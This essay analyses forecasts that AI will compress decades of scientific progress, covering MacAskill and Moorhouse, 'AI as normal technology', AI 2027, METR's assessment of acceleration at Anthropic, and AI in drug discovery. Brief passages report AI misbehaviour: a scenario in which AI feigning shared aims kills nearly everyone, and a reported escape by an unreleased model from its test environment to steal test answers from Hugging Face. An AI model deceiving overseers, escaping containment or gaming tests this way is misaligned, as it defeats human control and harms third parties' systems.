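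So far the calculation treats research as pure thought. To allow for laboratories and manual work, they give thinking a weight of 70 per cent and physical inputs 30 per cent, roughly the split between labour and other costs in American research spending. If the physical inputs do not grow at all, the 620 rises to about 7,400, which they round up to 10,000. The conservative scenario still exceeds that a thousand times over. (At one point they put the lower projection at ten billion-fold, but their own table has ten million.)

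A sceptic should object that the formula lets thinking replace equipment without limit, so that with enough thought, research in the same old laboratory could go at any speed. In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic version, which they credit to Phil Trammell. In this version, the pace rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because extra researchers eventually have almost nothing to do but wait for experiments. Ten million times the effort then makes technology grow about 13 times as fast, and they concede that the case for a tenfold speed-up no longer seems clear. The case is weaker still, because growth reaches that pace only at the end of the decade. The average is about seven times the current pace, so the decade would bring about 70 years of progress, and less once ideas get harder to find.

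The number of AI researchers therefore matters less than how far extra thinking can replace experiments, which nobody has measured on anything like this scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons for optimism. If experiments were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best ones. Investors would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, and later robots to staff them. AI researchers could also be expert in many fields at once and notice connections that specialists miss. These effects are all plausible and would raise the pace, but they don't show which of the two formulas is closer to the truth.

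### Doing without recursive self-improvement

Good and most of his successors based their arguments on AI that improves AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is roughly an even chance that AI doing AI research would make software progress accelerate. For the acceleration to last, each doubling of research effort has to at least double software performance. Most inventions fall far short of that, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959. It must have saved Xerox's engineers some time on the next model, but it did not lead to runaway improvement in photocopiers.

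The conservative scenario leaves out this feedback loop. Research effort grows because companies install more chips and algorithms keep improving at slightly below the current rate. This growth exceeds what the formula requires by so much that the loop seems unnecessary.

This depends on self-improvement more than it appears to. For the years before parity, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that algorithms improve in step with the size of training runs. In the conservative scenario, training runs stop growing, yet algorithms still become 10,000 times more efficient in ten years. The most likely explanation is that AI would be doing the research, which is a mild form of self-improvement even if it never accelerates. Without AI doing the research, the only growth might be the thousandfold increase in hardware for running AI. That is about enough under the simple formula, but only a tenth of what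 MacAskill and Moorhouse require once they allow for laboratories.

### The grand challenges

A grand challenge is a development that forces people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with the risk that misaligned AI takes over, but cover it briefly because others have written so much about it. They give more space to dangers that would remain even if the AI followed instructions.

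Some of these concern weapons. Engineered diseases could be far deadlier than natural ones, and enough lethal, insect-sized drones for everyone on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. Nuclear arsenals might also grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion" to follow the technological one, as robots build factories that build more robots, and a country whose industry grew a thousandfold could build a thousand times as many warheads.

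Others concern who holds power, and for how long. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" repeats Amodei's point that AI could replace people who might refuse a ruler's orders, and adds that a regime could copy loyal AI systems unchanged, much as religions have copied their scriptures. The first country or company to exploit resources in space might turn a short technological lead into a permanent one. Russia's better weapons helped it expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and it still benefits from the land. Competition could also reward whoever takes the most risks.

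The section on digital minds is the most unusual. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious, and companies will have commercial reasons both to make AI companions that seem to have feelings and to train AI to deny having any. If such systems deserved political rights, giving each copy a vote would let whichever system copied itself fastest win elections.

MacAskill and Moorhouse include opportunities among the challenges. They expect a century's worth of technology to more than double average incomes, and richer societies tend to spend more on safety. AI could help rivals reach agreements they cannot reach now, for instance by negotiating with secret information and then forgetting it. It could also improve public debate. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of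 months. They say they do not think fast progress would be worse than slow progress.

Like most of the dangers Amodei describes, some of these challenges do not depend on a tenfold speed-up. The question of digital minds could become urgent without one, because AI companies are already building systems that might qualify. Decisions about settling other stars will not be needed soon unless technology advances extremely fast.

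### What later AI could not settle

If aligned superintelligence is coming, MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems can be left to it, such as nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late. They think it would be a mistake to leave others. A group might use moderately advanced AI to seize a country before more advanced AI existed, and would then control the more advanced AI when it came. Some decisions also set precedents. They expected governments to reach major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted almost 60 years practically unchanged.

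The most interesting argument in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" is that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of a vastly richer future to a one-in-five chance of all of it. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share, which also gives it a motive to break any earlier agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard.

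Much of what "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" proposes for now is modest. Governments should let officials use the best AI models and train officials to use them. AI companies should decide in advance what their systems should do if, say, a president's orders conflict with the constitution. Everyone should agree on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Those researchers could also refuse, as a group, to work for reckless employers while employers still need them. The paper also suggests that missions beyond the solar system should require broad international consent.

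MacAskill and Moorhouse would also like to slow the fastest part of the explosion. One way would be to start the explosion sooner, because faster progress on algorithms now would leave fewer easy gains for AI to make all at once later. AI companies would welcome this proposal. Starting sooner helps only if governments use the longer transition to prepare, whereas most of the other proposals would be useful anyway. They compare preparation to home insurance, which people have to buy before a fire starts.

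### AI as normal technology

A month later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the main rival view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns the methods into products, people and firms adopt the products, and then organisations and laws change to make good use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model does not remove the limits on later stages. Jotwell, an online law journal, illustrates this with lawyers: a new language model is an invention and a research tool built on it is an innovation, but law firms still have to adopt the tool in large numbers.

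Both sides agree that institutions are slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse see this as the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it slows AI's effects on society. If hospitals and government agencies take 20 years to adopt an invention, society does not have to settle every question about it in the first two. The two sides are also forecasting different things. A century of discoveries could occur in ten years while most people's lives change at an ordinary pace.

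In September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defended their view of AI as a normal technology in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Many readers had warmed to this view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, which Narayanan and Kapoor said was a mistake. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if it keeps improving rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind. They also argued that an AI system capable of recursive self-improvement could not redesign itself out of obstacles that lie outside it. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

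Narayanan has since become more cautious about self-improvement. In a lecture in July 2026, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) addressed the compressed-progress claim directly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They cited Amodei's essay as an example of a view that often ignores organisational and regulatory bottlenecks, and observed that some of the industry's strongest critics hold the same view. This is a little unfair to the essay, which spends pages on what might limit AI. But they are right that knowing about a bottleneck should start a discussion about how to widen it, and that few people on either side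 are having that discussion.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) replied that the only real disagreement left is whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, but better. If so, companies could use it to manage other AI systems, and some of the delay from retraining staff or reorganising offices would disappear. But theahura is writing mainly about jobs, and an AI that could do any job would still have to wait for a five-year clinical trial to finish.

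A more serious difficulty is that some dangers can skip some of the stages. A terrorist group can release a disease without waiting for hospitals or insurers to adopt AI. AI research also skips stages, because the companies that make AI are its first users. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the scenario AI 2027, in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation in a laboratory, with the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect each advance to depend on experience of real use. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning defences that work whatever the AI does. That is sensible, but institutions slow to adopt AI will probably be slow to adopt defences too.

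In practice, the two sides want some of the same things. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan advised policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion. Getting officials to use AI, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, would do a bit of both.

### What mathematics has shown since

In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, listed long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data among the possible obstacles to AI doing good research independently. Litt thought some of them might soon be overcome, but warned against reading too much into recent progress. A year later they were no longer much of an obstacle to proving theorems.

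On 19 July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that dates from 1939. According to Fortune (2026), the result had passed verification by the next morning. Within two weeks OpenAI released proofs for ten problems and said the main question in each had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company put the cost at less than $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. In November, Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

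These results strongly support one premise of the growth argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that the best systems still fell short on long problems that call for creativity and trial and error, and they expected mathematics to be among the fields that would speed up most. They were right about mathematics, and the low cost suggests that this kind of thinking can become abundant. However, the results do not show how much faster progress will be. Solving a problem that was open for 167 years does not amount to 167 years of progress, because mathematicians were also doing other things.

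They also reveal little about the step from thinking to technology. Mathematics needs no laboratory or regulatory approval. Perhaps more importantly, a computer can check a proof quickly and with certainty, so a company can let its model fail thousands of times and keep the attempt that works. The equivalent check on a new drug is a trial that takes years. Theoretical computer science and much of software are similar to mathematics in this way. AI research is only partly similar, because although its experiments run on computers, the large ones are slow and expensive.

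MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields, so a century of progress in a decade is possible even if medicine makes none. But if fields like mathematics account for a fifth of ordinary progress and everything else continues at its old pace, those fields would have to move 46 times faster for the average to reach ten times the old pace. This is not impossible, but a 46-fold increase in theorems would raise productivity, the measure in their formula, much less than a 46-fold increase in useful machines.

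Opinions differ on whether the ability will spread. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz judged that the improvement in scientific reasoning was probably general. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with a clear test of success and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers without hesitation. That experiment bears more directly on whether AI can take over science, since scientists must choose questions as well as answer them. But the result is early, and the team plans to repeat the experiment with newer models.

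Mathematics also offers some evidence about adoption. Once people knew which ten problems OpenAI had solved, they tried other models on them, and Mowshowitz concluded that there had been an "overhang" of proofs within reach that nobody had asked for. Even in a field with almost no barriers, people took a while to use what they had. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, except that the delay was probably closer to months than to decades. Their own best example also both supports and weakens their case. They report that hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's slower "thinking" models almost a year after release, but that use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, so a change to one product removed much of the barrier.

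Outside such fields the evidence is thinner. The historian of technology Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds that people are taking up generative AI in such an ordinary way that it is almost boring. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly told the AI 2027 forecasters that the world in 2027 would look pretty much like 2025. That prediction will soon be easy to check for most of daily life, but the result will be weak evidence about MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade, which starts only when AI contributes as much to research as all the world's scientists.

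## AI 2027 and later forecasts: warnings that rest on AI companies' figures

MacAskill and Moorhouse thought their accelerated decade might not begin for another ten or twenty years. Other writers on AI risk expect a much earlier speed-up that begins inside AI companies, where AI would first take over the work of improving AI. These writers relied mainly on public data at first, but in late 2026 they shortened their forecasts because of figures from inside a single company.

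### Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays. He observed that the computing power behind the best models was growing roughly threefold a year, and that better algorithms were adding a similar gain. He argued that if both trends continued, AI could plausibly do the job of an AI researcher by 2027. A company could then run so many copies of it that a decade of algorithmic progress would take a year or less.

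That is a compressed-progress claim with a factor of at least 10, but it applies only to the algorithms behind AI, not to medicine or technology in general. Aschenbrenner took the growth rates largely from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends using public information; the factor of 10 was his own judgement. He thought the equivalent of 100 million extra researchers would achieve far less than one would expect from their number, because they would have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments.

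Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States should guard its AI laboratories much more closely and reach superintelligence before China. He later founded an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI, so his warning and his income now depend on much the same prediction.

### AI 2027 and its multiplier

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as AI takes over its research. In one of the two endings, AI that only pretends to share human aims kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down in time to regain control of its AI.

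The scenario measures the speed-up with a "progress multiplier", which compares how fast a company improves its algorithms with AI's help to how fast it would without it. In early 2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, so a week of work with AI brings as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it.

The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, to which the forecasters attribute about half of AI progress. If a company ordinarily makes one unit of progress a year, half from algorithms and half from more computing power, a multiplier of 1.5 raises the algorithmic part to 0.75 and leaves the other at 0.5, so progress is only 1.25 times as fast. In the scenario, the multiplier reaches 50 by September 2027. OpenBrain then makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week, and on the same assumption its AI improves about 25 times as fast overall.

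None of these figures measures the speed of science. Researchers often express AI progress as growth in "effective compute", a term that METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, explains in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). Tenfold growth means that a developer using the older model's algorithms would have needed ten times the older model's computing power to match the newer model. It does not measure how many more theorems or medicines the newer model will produce. When METR wrote that automation might compress many years of progress into months, it meant progress in AI.

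The date in the scenario's title came from the group's own modelling. METR had found that the length of the software tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling about every seven months. The forecasters extended this trend, which they assumed would probably steepen, to the point where AI could program as well as the best engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in the method. Nobody knows how long a task must be before success at it shows that AI can replace an engineer, and people who disagree about the shape of the curve get vastly different dates. The group had therefore started to also use AI companies' revenue and the amount by which AI speeds up their programmers, both of which depend much more on what the companies disclose.

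The group has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would rather keep than all their human programmers was late 2029. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that date up to mid-2028. The August update, which changed little, came before METR published its findings about Anthropic.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

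The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks up to 29 October 2026. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

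METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have a clear goal and a checkable result. The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the score had been rising by about 15 points a year and then began to rise by about 29. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

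Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The scale is also a problem. If points near the top are easier to gain than points lower down, a model can gain them twice as fast without improving twice as fast in any useful sense. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of the tests, which makes the top of the scale less reliable.

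METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably helped when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR found that AI was helping people build better AI, which is still some way from AI building its own successors. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

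Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of the METR team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

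On the day METR published, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried an Associated Press summary saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary left out the qualification about well-specified tasks.

Some evidence also comes from outside Anthropic. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on METR's tests of public models. They concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. Public models alone make a weaker case for acceleration, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that they could show a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but says the unreleased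 models rule this out.

### From twice as fast to an automated researcher in 2027

Five days after METR published its estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to make a forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. They calculated that this put actual AI progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 per cent.

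All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Neither forecast implies a century of progress in medicine by then.

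Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling matters so much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

1. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for AI as a whole to improve twice as fast.
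2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiments do not increase, the amount of work has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, AI may therefore have to multiply researchers' work by about ten.

The squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate, which ranges from 1.3 to 3. If AI is credited with 80 per cent of the increase and algorithms are again assumed to account for half of AI progress, the second step gives between 2 and 18 times as much research work. The low end would not be surprising, because METR's low figure would put AI's contribution at 1.24, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to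 Mowshowitz.

Cotra cites as support informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. But self-reports have a poor record. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down. Newer models probably do speed programmers up, and METR (2026) thinks its later estimate of the speed-up is too low, because programmers avoid submitting the tasks on which they expect AI to help most. Even so, in May METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because it was small and people are bad at answering such questions.

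A different weakness of counting code is that it can overstate gains in useful output, as the discussion of a post that METR's Thomas Kwa wrote in a personal capacity shows. If half of a researcher's time goes on tasks other than coding, and those can't be sped up, even instant coding can at most double useful output. Staff may write far more than twice as much code, but much of it will test ideas that turn out to be no good.

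Some researchers still expect a much longer wait. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that research involves much more than abstract reasoning, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit what automated researchers could do.

METR's findings count against the strictest version of this argument. If experiments already limited progress completely, more research work could not have sped it up at all. But experiments may become the limit later, if research work grows faster than the number of chips. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Someone choosing between Erdil and the AI Futures Project would need to read that part of the assessment most.

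### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy commits it to extra precautions when AI dramatically accelerates its research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company must observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the difference. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

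In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company conceded in the private version that it might plausibly have passed 2 overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that it had not.

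Anthropic then revised its position in its S-1, the document a company must file with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The October version warned investors that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic added that this had already happened once and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

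An early warning should rely partly on expectations, because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But as Zinner points out, the filing does not specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. The announcement is a company's forecast about itself, and nobody outside the company can test it yet.

### Are the critics advertising the product?

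The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. Vinsel noticed that critics of a technology often accept its promoters' inflated account of what it can do, then replace the benefits with dangers. This helps the sellers, because people who believe a machine might end the world will also believe it is very powerful. It also helps the critics, who get attention and grants. Meanwhile, duller problems that the technology already causes go unexamined.

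Whether this describes the AI forecasters depends on where they get their premises:

| Premise | Kind of evidence | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and algorithms were improving severalfold a year by 2024 | Outside measurement, mostly by Epoch AI | Largely |
| AI could complete longer and longer software tasks | Outside measurement by METR | Yes |
| Automated researchers would improve algorithms at least ten times as fast | Independent modelling | The reasoning, but not yet the result |
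| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast | Outside analysis of company data | In part |
| AI causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration | METR's judgement | No |
| AI makes Anthropic's staff about 12 times as productive | Company self-reports | No |
| Anthropic has met its threshold for acceleration | Company assertion, based on the progress it expects | No |
| A superhuman AI researcher will exist in 2027 | Independent modelling, largely from Anthropic's data | By the end of 2027 |

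Vinsel's objection fits the forecasts of 2026 better than the earlier ones. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* contained a lot of guesswork, but the trends behind them were mostly public. In Lifland and colleagues' November update, one method extends the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report, and another extends a graph the company shared of how much of its research AI does. Most of the other methods start from METR's estimate, which rests on Anthropic's data. The methods give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they share so much of their data.

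Yet the forecasters did not simply repeat the company's claims. In August the company publicly claimed less acceleration than METR thought its own figures showed. METR also employs people to find fault with such claims, and it had previously concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not support its conclusions. The AI Futures Project has no product to sell. The reference page *AI Futures Project* describes it as a charity funded entirely by donations and grants, although alarming forecasts may attract donors.

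People inside the companies make similar forecasts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he had reluctantly concluded from public information that there was at least a 60 per cent chance of AI building its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. His large financial stake in the company is a reason to examine his argument carefully, which readers can at least do because he relied on public information.

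People who want to prepare can answer Vinsel without settling who is right about the speed-up, because they can prepare for the possibility that a claim is true without believing it. Someone who sees only a one in ten chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 may still want companies to report how much of their research AI is doing, and outside evaluators to check those reports. These measures cost little and would be useful even if progress turned out to be slow.

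The answer works less well for drastic measures. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. If they are wrong about the danger, a pause would delay any benefits of AI, so governments would need better evidence for one than for a reporting rule. Vinsel's worry about neglected problems also remains, because officials who spend their time on automated researchers have less time for other issues.

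### What the warnings led to

*AI 2027* reached senior politicians quickly. J. D. Vance, the US vice president, said in May 2025 that he had read it. It is less clear whether he or the government did anything differently as a result.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that AI's abilities might soon grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

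*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) covers an appeal that had 1,134 signatures at launch and later 1,171. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and two co-founders of Anthropic, Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan. Their argument begins with the leading companies' assertion that they could be close to automating AI research. Many of the people making it help run those companies, so Vinsel's distinction between sellers and critics hardly applies.

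The timing suggests that events mattered at least as much as forecasts. According to 虎嗅网's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its test environment a week earlier and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a test. The article also raises the objection that regulation would make it harder for new companies to compete and so protect the market position of the signatories' employers.

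By September the heads of rival AI companies were calling for restraint. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought their competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. Later that month, several heads of state jointly called for control of the most advanced models. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, by demanding immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. After Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, the institute went further and published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

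Anthropic's policy includes plans for this stage, such as keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI systems to monitor people and other AI for suspicious behaviour. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Zinner quotes the company as saying "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly reads the original filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in but will not slow down unless its competitors do too.

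## The promise to cure all disease, and how biomedical researchers answered

Cures are among the benefits that leaders of AI companies promise most often, although these companies could greatly speed up their own research without helping any patients. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, made the broadest promise in April 2025, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He said on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI", as VentureBeat (2025) reported. Dattani and Trefethen, who present a podcast about medical innovation called *Hard Drugs*, opened an episode with the rest of his answer. He thought the goal was "within reach, maybe within the next decade or so", and added, "I don't see why not."

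Hassabis said "maybe" about both the cure and the date. Business Today's headline, *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025), kept the doubt about the cure but made the date sound much firmer.

In CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he also said that designing one drug takes an average of ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI could reduce this to "maybe months or maybe even weeks". Weeks may be realistic for designing a molecule. But ten years is roughly how long a drug takes to reach patients, and much of that time is spent on trials, which a better design tool does not remove.

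Hassabis has since restated the promise without a date. In May 2026, at Google's annual I/O conference, he said the company hoped to reinvent drug discovery "with the goal of one day solving all disease". Song discussed the line the next day in *‘Solve all diseases,’ you say?*. A few hours after the speech, Hassabis was more modest. Albergotti (2026) quotes him in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* as saying that Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company he founded within Google's parent Alphabet, aims at technology that cures "hundreds of diseases". Curing hundreds would be an extraordinary achievement, but there are thousands of rare diseases alone.

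Hassabis has made his own claim about compressed progress. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports him saying in June that AI with the full range of human abilities could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. Taken literally, that is 100 times as much change per year. In the same conversation, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among AI companies and asked for regulation quick enough to keep up. He stepped down as head of DeepMind in August (Bonk, 2026), but he still runs Isomorphic Labs.

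Jacob Trefethen describes two views of such promises, whose holders rarely engage with each other. Many of his friends in San Francisco think that the facts about the human body can be discovered, that clever people are scarce, and that hundreds of millions of AI scientists would soon find out what keeps people healthy. Practising scientists and drug developers more often reply that biology is hard even to measure, and that discovery is mostly not what slows medical progress.

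### What faster discovery saves

Suppose a new medicine takes 12 years to reach patients, with four years to find a molecule worth testing in people and eight for trials and approval. If AI made discovery ten times faster, that stage would take 0.4 years and the whole process 8.4, so the medicine would arrive only about 1.4 times as fast. Further gains would add very little, because even if discovery were 1,000 times faster and took a day and a half, patients would still wait eight years for trials and approval.

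Eight years is a reasonable figure for the second stage. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the US regulator's description of the three phases. Phase 1 takes several months and tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 takes up to two years and looks for signs that the drug works. Phase 3 takes one to four years and compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients. At the slow end, the three phases take nearly seven years, not counting the final review or any gaps between phases.

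Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist by training who co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper, explains why AI would not automatically eliminate this time. She wrote *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* in reply to a 2026 interview in which Amodei suggested that trials might take a year once AI designed better drugs. She thinks he confused a drug's chance of succeeding with the time it takes to find out whether it does. However good the drug is, researchers have to recruit patients, then wait for their bodies to respond and for any side effects to appear. For a treatment that slows ageing, showing that people live longer could mean following large numbers of them for decades.

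Teslo is right that confidence in a drug does not shorten its trial, but a much more effective drug can have a shorter one. This is the strongest version of Amodei's argument. Imagine a trial that gives 1,000 patients the drug and 1,000 a placebo, where 2 per cent of untreated patients break a bone each year. If the drug prevented a fifth of fractures, about 16 patients taking it would break a bone in the first year, against 20 taking the placebo, and that difference could easily be luck. If it prevented nearly all fractures, the result might be one against 20, which would be convincing. Teslo accepts that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. Few drugs are that good, though, and a one-year trial cannot reveal a side effect that takes five years to develop. A new drug also has less room to improve on a treatment that is already fairly effective.

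### What a higher success rate would change

About 90 per cent of the drugs that enter trials fail. This gives optimists their best reply, because the wait for a cure includes the time spent on earlier attempts that failed.

Suppose companies try one drug after another against a disease, and each attempt takes the full 12 years. With a 10 per cent chance of success each time, they need ten attempts on average, or 120 years. If AI raises the chance to 50 per cent and also speeds up discovery tenfold, they need an average of two attempts of 8.4 years each, or about 17 years. The cure would arrive in about a seventh of the time, even though the trials would be no shorter. In practice companies test several drugs at once and drop many failures early, so they would save less time. But with the higher success rate, trials using the same number of patients and clinics would yield five times as many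 successful drugs.

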